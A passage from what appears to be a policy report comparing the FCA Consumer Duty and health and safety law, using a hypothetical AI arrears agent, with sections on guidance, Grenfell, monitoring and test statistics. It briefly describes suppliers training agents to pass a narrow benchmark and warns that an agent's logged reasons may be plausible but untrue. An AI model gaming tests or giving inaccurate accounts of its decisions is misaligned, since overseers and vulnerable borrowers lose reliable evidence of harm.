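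A breach need not involve many people. The cross-cutting rules apply to groups of customers when a firm designs a product, and to the individual customer when the firm deals with one. The lender designs the agent for a group, but each conversation is with an individual. If a customer tells the agent that they are skipping meals to keep up the payments, and the agent proposes a higher payment, that single conversation may be a breach, because the lender had the information and responded wrongly to it.

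Averages can hide a worse problem. Suppose that 10,000 of the agent's 200,000 conversations a year are with customers in acute distress, who give muddled answers and agree to whatever will end the conversation. The agent arranges unaffordable plans in 12% of these conversations and in 0.5% of the others:

| Customers | Conversations | Unaffordable plans | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In acute distress | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
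| All others | 190,000 | 950 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **200,000** | **2,150** | **1.1%** |

The lender could truthfully report that the agent avoids unaffordable plans in almost 99% of conversations, even though more than half of the unaffordable plans go to the 5% of customers least able to cope with them. The FCA expects firms to notice when a group, such as vulnerable customers, gets systematically poorer outcomes, and says this may mean the firm is not meeting the Duty for that group. Its examples of bad faith include biased algorithms that produce systematically worse results for some customers without objective justification.

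Here the layers of the Duty lead to the same conclusion. The lender should have tested the agent on distressed customers before launch (products and services), checked that they understood what they were agreeing to (understanding), and given them a way to reach staff (support). Once the lender's outcomes monitoring reveals the pattern, the harm is foreseeable, and continuing unchanged would be very hard to reconcile with good faith. The price and value outcome matters less, unless missed payments on the bad plans trigger fees.

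### How it differs from the health and safety duty

The Consumer Duty protects only actual and potential customers, whereas health and safety law can protect even a passer-by. The lender therefore does not owe the Consumer Duty to the borrower's partner, who also lives in the unheated flat.

The Consumer Duty and health and safety law also cover different harms. The Duty mainly concerns financial harm, which health and safety law leaves out, though the Duty's support rules count delay, distress and inconvenience among the unreasonable costs that a firm must not impose. Neither was written to cover every harm an AI system can cause, so a false accusation or a leak of private messages might fall outside both.

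Cost counts differently under the two duties. Suppose the lender could prevent all 1,200 bad plans by passing all 10,000 distressed customers to trained staff, at £60 each or £600,000 a year. If each bad plan costs the customer £300 in fees and unpaid bills, the benefit is £360,000, and the cost is about 1.7 times that. Under a test of gross disproportion with a factor of three, the lender would have to pay for the staff, because the cost is less than three times the benefit.

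The Consumer Duty has no such ratio, only the standard of the prudent firm. The guidance does include one useful test, whether the firm applies the same standards and capabilities to customer outcomes as to generating sales. If a lender tests its sales chatbot every week and its arrears agent once a year, it will struggle to justify the difference on grounds of cost. Still, health and safety law gives a clearer answer to a firm considering a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it saves, even with the disagreement over the right ratio.

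Foreseeability also plays a different role. For an employer, it helps decide which precautions are reasonably practicable. In the Consumer Duty, it is part of the rule against causing harm, so a firm does not breach that rule if no prudent firm could have expected the harm. This makes the Duty more lenient towards new kinds of failure.

The largest difference is that the Consumer Duty requires firms to do some good as well as avoid harm. An agent that refused every repayment plan would never arrange an unaffordable one, but it would leave customers with mounting charges and no way to stop them, and the lender would fail the third cross-cutting rule. A lender therefore has to count the good plans the agent turns down as well as the bad ones it accepts. However, the duty does not make the lender a fiduciary, bound to put the customer's interests before its own, or require it to give advice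 it would not otherwise have given.

### The 2026 proposals

In its 2025 Mansion House package, the government asked the FCA to look at whether the Duty was burdening wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other financial businesses. The FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026) set out the resulting proposals for consultation from 29 June to 18 September. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027, and the existing rules apply until then.

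The proposals leave the Duty's basic standard alone and mostly change its reach and the work that goes with it:

- The Duty would generally cover only customers who usually live in the UK.
- Several activities remote from retail customers, such as market making, would be expressly outside it.
- Where several firms create a product, the detailed duties would fall on those with substantive control.
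- A firm could reasonably rely on information from others in the chain, unless it had clear signs of harm.
- Firms would collect only data that helps them to understand their effect on customers, and would not need a separate board report on the Duty.

The FCA says some firms have applied the Duty more widely and intensively than it intended, gathering large amounts of data they never use and, in some cases, producing board papers that look disproportionate. It suggests they may do this to be sure of complying with high-level expectations. Engineers make much the same complaint about "reasonably practicable". Simon Walls, the FCA's executive director of markets, said in International Adviser's *Non-UK wholesale business removed from Consumer Duty scope* that the Duty "was never intended to become a Wholesale Duty".

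Some in the industry wanted to go further and exclude wholesale firms altogether. The FCA refused because making distributors answer for the whole chain could weaken accountability and would not fix the poor flow of information between firms. The title of a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith describes the package as many changes that amount to little overall.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2026), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, noted that the proposals focus on firms and chose to answer only a few of the questions. In earlier discussions it had stressed that customers need to know whom to approach for redress when something goes wrong in a long chain of firms. The FCA replies that clearer roles will help with this, and has promised to monitor complaints and other data for signs of increased harm. Clearer roles should help, but a right to rely on other firms also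 makes it easier for each firm to assume that another is checking.

Little would change for the arrears lender, because its customers live in the UK and it deals with them directly. In a draft example about short-term loans, a lender is still expected to act if its monitoring shows that its own charges are trapping people with little financial resilience. A lender that outsources work would also remain responsible for the results, so the new freedom to rely on others would be a weak excuse for a faulty agent.

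In March 2026 the FCA proposed replacing some prescriptive rules on pensions and investment advice with greater reliance on principles, including the Duty, as Mondaq reports. But small firms have asked for more explanation. In October the FCA promised small advice firms a dedicated guide to its expectations after hearing that advisers liked one it had piloted for credit brokers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA small firms guide to help businesses respond in 'proportionate' way* (2026).

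## How regulators explain what a general duty requires

A small lender cannot work out what to do from the words "avoid causing foreseeable harm" alone, so British regulators publish advice on what their general duties mean in practice. Some of this advice can settle a point in a criminal trial, while other advice is only a web page of examples.

### From a broad duty to weekly checks

For cooling towers like the Science Museum's, for example, HSE's approved code of practice on legionella, L8, turns the operator's general duty into specific tasks: assess the risk, put a competent person in charge, write a control scheme, carry it out and keep records. HSE's separate technical guidance, HSG274, specifies individual checks, including a weekly test for general bacteria in the cooling water and a legionella test at least every three months.

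In 2013, HSE moved most of the technical detail out of L8 and into ordinary guidance, which it can revise without a minister's consent. This makes it easier to update the parts most likely to go out of date.

### What an approved code does in court

Section 16 of the Act allows HSE to approve a code of practice after consulting other interested bodies and obtaining a minister's consent. Under section 17, departing from a code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecution proves that a defendant departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matching part of the prosecution's case as proved, unless the defendant shows that it complied with the duty in another way.

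Suppose HSE approves a code under which a supervisor must be able to override scheduling software during a shift. A warehouse has no such supervisor, and a forklift hits a picker who is rushing to meet a target. Once the prosecution has proved that the warehouse did not follow the code, the warehouse must show that it controlled the pace of work in another way, perhaps with a fixed limit on targets. If the same advice appeared only in ordinary HSE guidance, the prosecution could still offer it as evidence of good practice, but the court would decide how much it mattered.

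An approved code makes less difference than it appears to, because section 40 already requires a defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. It mainly adds certainty about which precautions a court will expect to see.

Section 17 gives no matching protection to an employer that follows a code. HSE's codes instead state that anyone who follows their advice will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters covered. The employer is still responsible for hazards that the code leaves out.

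Approved codes work best for narrow hazards. In 2013 HSE withdrew its code on the general regulations for managing health and safety and relied on ordinary guidance instead. A code on warehouse scheduling software could be quite exact, but a code on AI in general would probably just restate the duty at greater length.

### How FCA guidance differs

The FCA marks each provision in its rulebook with a letter, including "R" for a binding rule and "G" for guidance. It does not presume that a firm has broken a rule because it departed from the related guidance, whereas section 17 makes it riskier to depart from a code. Following the guidance does make a firm safer, because if the firm does so in the circumstances the guidance covers, the FCA proceeds as if it has complied with the part of the rule the guidance addresses.

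The FCA could write something closer to an approved code. Financial services law allows it to make "evidential provisions", marked "E", and a breach of one can tend to show a breach of the main rule.

Examples of good and poor practice are less formal than guidance, but they can still affect enforcement. Under its penalties policy, the FCA says it will not act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance or supporting materials at the time. It has also used such materials in enforcement to help judge whether a firm could have predicted that its conduct fell short. A firm that ignores a published example of poor practice may therefore have to explain why later.

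| Advice | If a firm departs from it | If a firm follows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved code** | The firm must show that it complied another way | HSE treats this as enough on the matters covered |
| **Ordinary HSE guidance** | A court may treat the guidance as evidence of good practice | HSE normally treats this as enough |
| **FCA guidance** | The FCA does not presume a breach | The FCA proceeds as if the firm complied |
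| **FCA examples** | The FCA may treat them as a warning the firm had | The FCA will not act if it considers the conduct in line with them |

The last column describes regulators' promises, which do not bind a court. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints, considers the regulator's guidance and good industry practice when judging what is fair, so guidance that is not legally binding can still affect who gets compensation.

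### The FCA's examples on AI

In 2024, the FCA's own board asked how anyone could "foresee harm" from AI under the Consumer Duty, according to *FCA Board Focuses on AI* by Davis, Maclean and colleagues. The FCA still declined to write special rules for AI and kept to its position as a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator", quoted in Out-Law News' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*.

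In a report published on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators were not doing enough about AI. It called on the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to avoid blame for the harm it causes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* points out that the committee's report has no legislative force but did make the regulators respond. The FCA and the Treasury both replied that they would rely mainly on existing frameworks and provide more guidance.

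The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, draws its examples from talks with industry, supervisory work and the AI Lab, a scheme in which firms experiment with AI or test it on the market under supervision. These sources are better evidence than a regulator's guesses about what might go wrong. But firms that volunteer for a regulator's testing scheme are probably more careful than average, so a typical small lender may find the good practice hard to copy.

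According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that they deal with testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. The examples create no new requirements, and firms remain responsible for AI that third parties supply. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) highlights the risk that firms will depend too heavily on those suppliers.

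This advice is fairly practical for the arrears agent. A lender that tested results by group would discover how badly the agent serves customers in acute distress. Assigning responsibility might mean naming a manager with the power to pause the agent. To prepare for disruption, the lender would need to know who will handle nearly 550 conversations a day if the model company's service fails.

Because the examples add no requirements, they cannot set how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how much testing is enough before launch. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects, and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers. Under the FCA's senior managers regime, named individuals are personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. Addleshaw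 Goddard had described the same problem earlier in the year. The FCA had ruled out a dedicated senior manager role for AI, and firms had to work out for themselves which executive should be accountable for it.

AI agents that act on customers' behalf raise further problems, such as how to establish an agent's identity and what authority the customer has given it. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, promised a framework on these points in a speech on the day the examples came out, but EconoTimes reports that the FCA set no deadline. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers.

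The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline and covered both of its subjects, but it provided examples rather than the comprehensive guidance the committee had asked for.

### When examples harden into rules

TheCityUK, which represents British financial and professional services, consulted its members for its *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* and found them divided over further clarification from the FCA. Some wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others warned that extra clarification "must not harden into de facto prescriptive rules" and wanted the FCA to show evidence of a problem before offering advice on it.

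The fear is reasonable, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose the lender has its own way of testing the arrears agent, which works as well as the method in an FCA example and costs £40,000 a year less. Suppose also that using it creates a 10% chance each year that the FCA asks for a justification, which would cost £500,000 in lawyers, experts and staff time. The lender will use its own method only if

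saving > chance of a challenge × cost of a challenge

The right-hand side is £50,000, so the lender copies the example even though no law requires it. If the chance were 5%, the figure would be £25,000 and the lender would keep its own method. Firms are therefore most likely to treat examples as requirements when they expect close scrutiny and can't tell how the regulator will react to an alternative.

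Lawyers' advice also makes compliance officers unlikely to treat the examples as optional. Before the examples came out, the law firm TLT predicted in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that they would "set clearer benchmarks". Afterwards, Latham & Watkins advised firms to map each use of AI against the good and poor practices and be ready to show evidence. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned of supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had found at more than 200 companies.

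One precedent is an open letter that the Financial Services Authority published in 2010, listing common failings in the sale of payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job. The banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the regulator was using broad Principles to create obligations that its detailed rules did not contain. It lost in 2011, when the High Court held that the Principles always apply and the specific rules add to them. Firms eventually paid customers more than £38 billion over these policies, although the letter was only one part of the scandal.

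Those who object to hardening sometimes still want detail. TheCityUK's response also asks for clearer expectations, or a code of practice, for providers of general-purpose and agentic AI, many of which compete with its members but fall outside the FCA's remit. The industry seems more willing to accept detail when it applies to others. Both positions may still be right, since a supplier with no obligations needs a code more than a bank that is already subject to the Consumer Duty.

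### Is the duty really one of due diligence?

Reed and colleagues argue that guidance and enforcement policy reduce an apparently absolute duty to achieve an outcome to something like a duty of due diligence. They compare four regimes, covering online content, data protection, British financial services and the EU AI Act, and find that firms comply mainly through governance. A firm identifies its risks, puts safeguards in place, monitors for failure and improves the safeguards. On this view, a lender that takes all four steps conscientiously has met its duty in practice, even if the agent harms somebody.

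Microsoft helped pay for this research, as the paper discloses, and a due diligence standard would suit most large technology companies. But the paper also recommends that regulation cover AI developers, which would not suit Microsoft, and anyone can check its argument against published law.

Approved codes only partly support the argument. A defendant that departed from a code has to show that it met the duty in another way, and proof of a conscientious procedure may not be enough. Two older cases show the difference between following a careful procedure and meeting the duty. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged a customer more than the advertised price because its manager had failed to check the shelves. Consumer law at the time allowed a defence of due diligence, and Tesco escaped liability because it had a sound system for supervising its managers. In *R v British Steel* (1995),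 a worker died when a steel platform collapsed during a job supervised by one of the company's engineers. British Steel argued that its senior management had taken reasonable care by delegating to a competent person. The Court of Appeal rejected this because section 3 of the 1974 Act required the company to do what was reasonably practicable, and care by senior management alone did not meet that requirement.

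If health and safety law covered the arrears agent, good governance at head office would not protect a lender from liability for missing a cheap and obvious safeguard. The Consumer Duty is closer to what Reed and colleagues describe, since the test is what a prudent firm would do and the FCA promises not to pursue conduct that it considers in line with its guidance. Even there, the duty falls short of a guarantee mainly because the rules themselves require only reasonable conduct. Guidance and enforcement policy mostly settle which steps count as reasonable, so whoever writes the guidance has a great deal of power, and errors in it are dangerous.

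### Grenfell Tower and Approved Document B

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the building's cladding and killed 72 people. The law on external walls was outcome-based. Under Requirement B4 of the Building Regulations, they must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. In its first report, in 2019, the public inquiry found that the tower's walls had not met this requirement and had actively helped the fire spread.

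Builders looked for the detail in Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety. It allowed the outer surface of a tall building's walls to be rated "Class 0". The tests for that rating measured how a material's surface behaved in a fire, which was a poor measure of the fire risk from panels with flammable plastic between two thin sheets of aluminium. These panels could get a Class 0 rating, and contractors fitted them to Grenfell Tower.

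Another paragraph said insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings should be of limited combustibility. The official responsible for the guidance believed "filler" covered the plastic core of a panel, but many in the industry did not read it that way. At a meeting in 2014, cladding specialists told him the wording was unclear. He agreed a clarification was needed, but the department never published one.

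The inquiry's 2024 final report found that many people in construction treated the guidance as a definitive statement of the law. The Building Act 1984 encouraged this, because section 7 lets a builder rely on compliance with an approved document as evidence that it did not break the regulations. Section 17 of the 1974 Act contains no equivalent for a defendant that followed a code. Such a protection saves honest firms a lot of trouble when the guidance is good, but it also rewards them for following bad guidance without further thought.

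The government also had better information than its guidance reflected. In large-scale fire tests it commissioned in 2001, panels with the same kind of plastic core burned violently, but it did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. In 2013, after a fatal fire at another London tower block, a coroner asked for clearer guidance, but officials did not treat the request as urgent.

The inquiry blamed bad guidance. It also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire, and that the designers and contractors had been careless. Clearer guidance might not have stopped all of them, but it would have removed their easiest excuse.

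The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator issued guidance that accepted a score of 95% on a standard set of test conversations as evidence that an arrears agent was safe, and the set included hardly any conversations with people in acute distress. Suppliers would train their agents to pass the test, and lenders would file the certificate. The general duty would still require lenders to avoid foreseeable harm, but few would check anything except the score. The inquiry recommended that each section of Approved Document B carry a clear warning that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the law. Such a warning is useful, but it is more important to make someone responsible for changing the guidance when complaints or tests show that it is wrong.

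### From principles to rules

The government responded to Grenfell partly with a prescriptive rule. Since December 2018, regulations in England have banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high. If the main materials of such a wall fail the required classification, the builder no longer has to judge whether the wall "adequately" resists fire.

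In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues tried to plan this kind of change in advance for developers of the most capable AI systems. They argued for starting with principles because the risks were poorly understood, many safety practices were still new, and developers were better placed than regulators to improve them. They also assumed that developers' incentives did not match the public interest, so they wanted close oversight from the start. They thought regulators would find it easier to judge whether a company's practices were adequate than to write detailed rules, but urgently needed more expertise even to make those judgments. They reviewed nine safety practices, including model evaluations and vulnerability reporting, and accepted that lawmakers could already write some requirements as rules. If their assumptions were wrong, a more rules-heavy approach might be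 better.

The European Union has since partly adopted this approach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a much more detailed code of practice on how to do so. Under the Act, a developer that does not follow an approved code or a recognised technical standard must show that it complies by other adequate means. This is close to the rule in section 17, although the developer makes its case to the Commission and not to a criminal court.

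British financial regulation has become more detailed but no more binding. Since the 2024 proposal, the FCA has added examples and then expectations for AI agents, but no AI-specific rules. This is a sensible way to begin, but the argument for continuing without such rules is weaker for deployers than it was for developers. A lender that buys an agent from a supplier is not well placed to invent new safety methods, and there are far too many lenders for the FCA to watch each one closely.

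The FCA could instead use its examples to decide which rules to write. If its supervisors keep finding that the worst cases involve arrears agents that could not pass a distressed customer to a human, it could require every lender to make that handover possible and leave the rest to the general duty. It would need to say in advance how many such cases would justify a rule, and count them as they arise.

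## How firms show that they are complying

A builder who must fit a handrail of a certain height can prove compliance by measuring it, but a lender under a general duty has to show that its choices were reasonable. It does so with a series of records, each of which depends on the one before.

In the arrears example, the lender first assesses the risks, and should recognise that customers in distress may agree to payments they can't afford. It then chooses a control, such as passing the conversation to staff when a customer mentions going without food or heating. It tests whether the agent hands over in those cases, monitors whether it still does so with real customers, and corrects any failures, which includes putting things right for customers already affected. The board reviews the results and decides whether to spend more on the agent or withdraw it.

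A gap in an early step weakens every later one. If the assessment overlooked distress, the testers will probably not simulate distressed customers, and the board will see a good score on a test that left out the main danger. Firms can neglect the later steps just as easily. A lender, for example, could prove that 5,000 handovers to staff took place on time without knowing what the staff did next.

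### Records under the two British duties

Under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, every employer must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks its work creates. It must review the assessment after a significant change, or if it has reason to think the assessment is no longer valid. An employer with five or more staff must also write down the significant findings. Other regulations require employers to report deaths, certain injuries and some dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as a crane collapse. Employers keep most of the remaining paperwork on file until an inspector asks for it.

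Operators of the most dangerous sites must also give the regulator a written account of how they control major hazards. In July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has found the major hazards and controlled them. An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and must then follow the arrangements in it. Large chemical sites on land must submit a similar document, called a safety report.

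An ordinary risk assessment lists hazards and precautions, but a safety case must also explain why the precautions are enough. That takes a lot of expert time from both the firm and the regulator, so Britain has mostly kept safety cases for places where one accident could kill many people. A safety case for a lender's AI arrears agent would not be worth the expense.

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes its customers get, including whether any group does worse than another. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024), the firm's board must approve a report on the results at least once a year, agree any action needed, and confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm complies. The board must also check that the firm's future strategy is consistent with the Duty. The FCA's 2026 proposals would drop the need for a separate report. The 1974 Act requires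 no annual statement of this kind.

Monitoring matters more under the Consumer Duty than under workplace safety law because the harm is harder to see. An employer learns of a crushed hand straight away, but a firm may receive a customer's payments on time for months without knowing that the customer is skipping meals to afford them.

The FCA reviewed the first annual reports of 180 firms, including 55 smaller ones. Some boards had demanded more information, and one board member refused to accept that existing plans would fix problems affecting vulnerable customers. Elsewhere, compliance staff had written almost the whole report. One firm described in detail how it supported vulnerable customers, although fewer than half of them were getting good outcomes according to its own data. Annual approval makes the board accountable for the report, but someone still has to check the text against the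 data.

### The FCA's July 2026 reviews

Two years later, the FCA looked more closely at what firms do with their data. Its *Products and services* (2026) draws on a qualitative survey of 38 firms from October 2025, in sectors from banking to funeral plans. *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) draws on a survey of 56 firms, board reports and answers to information requests. The FCA mostly writes that "some" or "many" firms had a particular failing, so the reviews help explain how monitoring goes wrong but can't show how often.

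One recurring failure was that firms had not decided what a good outcome was. Some had a broad definition and a list of indicators but did not explain how the two were related. Others relied on measures of activity, such as conversion rates (the share of people who go on to buy). One firm had set thresholds for complaints and customer retention but could not consistently explain what it had based them on.

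If the arrears lender measures success by the number of plans agreed, the agent will score best when it accepts whatever customers offer. A better definition of success might be that customers keep to their plans for six months and can still pay for rent, food and heating. The lender could find from its data that customers were not managing this. The FCA praises a firm that wrote such definitions for each of its main products, covering what customers should experience when they join, use the service and leave.

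Other firms collected data but could not show that it led to improvements. One said it monitored several parts of its service but could not consistently show where anyone had discussed the data, what they had decided or whether those decisions had helped. Another found that customers had trouble with its live chat and agreed to train staff and improve handovers, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between staff. By contrast, a firm that examined its rejected applications found that some sales channels were sending it people without enough income or savings, and it ended two paid partnerships.

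In the case closest to the arrears agent, from the FCA's review of products and services, a firm let borrowers change the dates and amounts of their loan repayments online. The firm could report that customers and staff liked the option, and that an unexpected number of users had identified themselves as vulnerable, but it could not say whether borrowers were better off. Popularity is weak evidence that they were, because people may like a tool that lets them promise repayments they can't afford.

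Some of the FCA's examples of good practice have a similar weakness. One firm added a chat function to its app and used AI to direct customers to the right team. Its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours, but the FCA gives no figures on whether the answers were correct. Another firm tried an AI tool that predicts which communications will confuse customers. Its predictions largely matched earlier tests on people, but the comparison covered only a handful of communications.

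The FCA also criticised a small firm for relying almost entirely on the number of complaints, since some customers get poor outcomes without complaining. Customers in arrears are especially likely to stay silent because they may be ashamed. Small firms can still produce decent evidence cheaply, as the FCA accepts a few well-chosen indicators, checks of individual files, and a simple log of problems, actions and deadlines.

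### Ofcom's review of online platforms

The Online Safety Act 2023, a test of a newer process duty, requires online platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and that children will come to harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. According to its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles*, the assessments must be "suitable and sufficient", the same phrase as in health and safety law.

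Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 records that Ofcom requested from platforms in the first year. Of these, 72 assessed illegal content and 32 assessed risks to children, according to the law firm Katten's *New Year New Risk Assessment*. Another law firm, Wiggin, notes in *What can we learn* that the records came mainly from platforms with large audiences or high risks. They may well be better than the average for the estimated 100,000 sites within the Act.

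Almost all the platforms sent their records on time, and most identified the risk factors Ofcom expected. But 69 of the 104 records named nobody as responsible for the assessment, and Katten reports that there was surprisingly little evidence on whether safety measures worked. Platforms also made too little use of their users' complaints. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed, which the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) cites as a sign that platforms did not take the exercise seriously.

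Some platforms seem to have treated a lack of data as proof of low risk. Ofcom wants them to justify that conclusion, and cites a video games company as a better example. According to Wiggin, the company had moderators and user controls but still rated its remaining risk of illegal hate speech as high because of the size of its service and the reports it received about voice chat. A regulator that wants honest assessments has to avoid punishing companies just for rating their risk as high.

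Ofcom's scrutiny led some platforms to revise their assessments. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that the regulator raised serious concerns with 11 platforms, all of which sent revised assessments or further information. Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content after the enforcement team stepped in, and Ofcom says the new assessment will oblige Snapchat to adopt a broad range of safety measures. However, specialist teams had to read more than 10,000 pages to review about 100 records. A regulator of AI deployers, with far more firms to cover, would have to choose which assessments to read.

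Ofcom demanded second-year assessments for 43 services by the end of July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Lessons in online safety* that Ofcom also planned to check whether platforms assess the risks of generative AI functions before adding them.

### What AI adds

AI makes some evidence easier to collect. A lender can log every conversation, along with the model's version, its instructions and any changes it made to the customer's account. The lender can also run thousands of tests before release, with simulated customers who mistype their wages, contradict themselves or become upset.

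Some of the new evidence is unreliable or incomplete. An agent can log its reasons for accepting a payment, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation will be plausible but not necessarily true. Software that flags worrying conversations mostly finds the kinds of failure it has been told to look for. The lender therefore also needs staff to read a random sample of conversations and sort complaints by cause. It should break the results down by customer group, since combined figures can hide differences between groups, as the FCA warns in its review of outcomes monitoring.

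Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. An agent that handled distressed customers well may handle them badly after the model company updates its model. The lender should require its supplier to announce updates. It should also repeat the most important tests before accepting an update, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms that are ready to use an AI system. It helps them work out how to evaluate and monitor the system in real conditions. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides the technical support. According to the FCA, the first group included the lender Gain Credit and the banks Monzo and NatWest, and the uses being tested included debt resolution. A second group of eight firms began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too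 early to judge whether the scheme works.

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) gives some idea of what firms find difficult. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or they needed 95%, and whether an AI system had to outperform staff or only match them. They warned that AI systems can behave very differently in live use than in tests, and that suppliers continuously update large models in ways users cannot see. Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms, and many of the others were consultancies or technology companies that could profit from more testing. Even so, a lender can check both warnings against its own logs.

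### What 3,000 successful tests prove

Suppose the lender runs 3,000 independent tests that represent its real conversations, and finds no serious failure. A serious failure might be agreeing to a plan that leaves the customer without money for food. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The lender can find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with its results by setting this chance at 5%:

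(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 0.1%, the lender would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Dividing three by the number of tests is a shortcut for estimating this bound, known as the "rule of three". At a rate of 0.1%, the lender would expect about 200 serious failures in 200,000 conversations a year.

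Now suppose that 150 of the tests simulated vulnerable customers, who account for 10,000 of the real conversations.

| Customers | Tests without failure | 95% upper bound | Conversations a year | Failures at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 3,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 200 |
| **Vulnerable** | 150 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

The two figures of 200 are separate limits, so the lender should not add them. They match because vulnerable customers make up 5% of both the tests and the conversations. Even with a representative sample, the lender can't rule out 200 failures a year, all affecting vulnerable customers.

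The lender can lower the bound for vulnerable customers by testing that group more heavily. If it runs 1,500 tests on them and all succeed, the bound falls to 0.2%, or 20 conversations a year. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the overall bound to about 0.16%, or 316 conversations, so the lender must report failures honestly rather than rerun the tests until none fail.

Firms can still find common faults with small samples. In the earlier example, the agent arranged unaffordable plans in 12% of conversations with acutely distressed customers, so testing 150 such conversations would have revealed about 18 unaffordable plans.

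The bounds hold only if the tests are independent. If the lender wrote 30 scripts and ran each one 100 times with small changes in wording, it might learn little more than it would from 30 tests. The bound would then be nearly 10%, or about 19,000 conversations a year. The tests must also resemble real conversations. If the simulated customers all write clearly in English and a tenth of real customers do not, the tests provide no bound on the failure rate in those 20,000 conversations.

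The calculated bounds remain correct for the conditions the lender tested, but they become less reliable as conditions drift. The mix of customers may change, for instance when a rise in interest rates brings more self-employed borrowers into arrears. The model may change through an update. Reed and colleagues also describe how an agent's behaviour can shift as its interactions accumulate.

Random checks can detect drift, though slowly. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious failure to 0.5%, and staff read 100 random conversations a week. They have a 39% chance of seeing a failure in the first week and need six weeks to reach a 95% chance. By then, the agent will have failed about 115 customers. If the staff recognise only half of the failures they read, they will need about twice as long. The lender should therefore read many more conversations just after an update and fewer once the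 results are stable.

### When the paperwork replaces the work

A firm can produce every record in the chain without making anyone safer. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes an especially bad example. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, had a safety case completed in 2005. In September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

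BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

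He also criticised safety cases more generally for being too long, written by outside consultants with little help from the people who operated the equipment, and then left unused. He wanted to keep them but make them short, easy to understand and written in-house. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion.

The Nimrod safety case had more resources than most AI deployers could provide, so demanding a longer document from the arrears lender is unlikely to help. A regulator could instead choose 50 of the agent's conversations at random and ask the lender to show from its records which risk applied to each, which control should have operated, whether it did, and who acted if it didn't. A lender that complied only on paper would struggle to do this. The lender could also record before launch what result would make it pause the agent, so that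 a bad result is harder to explain away later. If the regulator still doubts the records, it can order an independent review.

### Evidence against the firm

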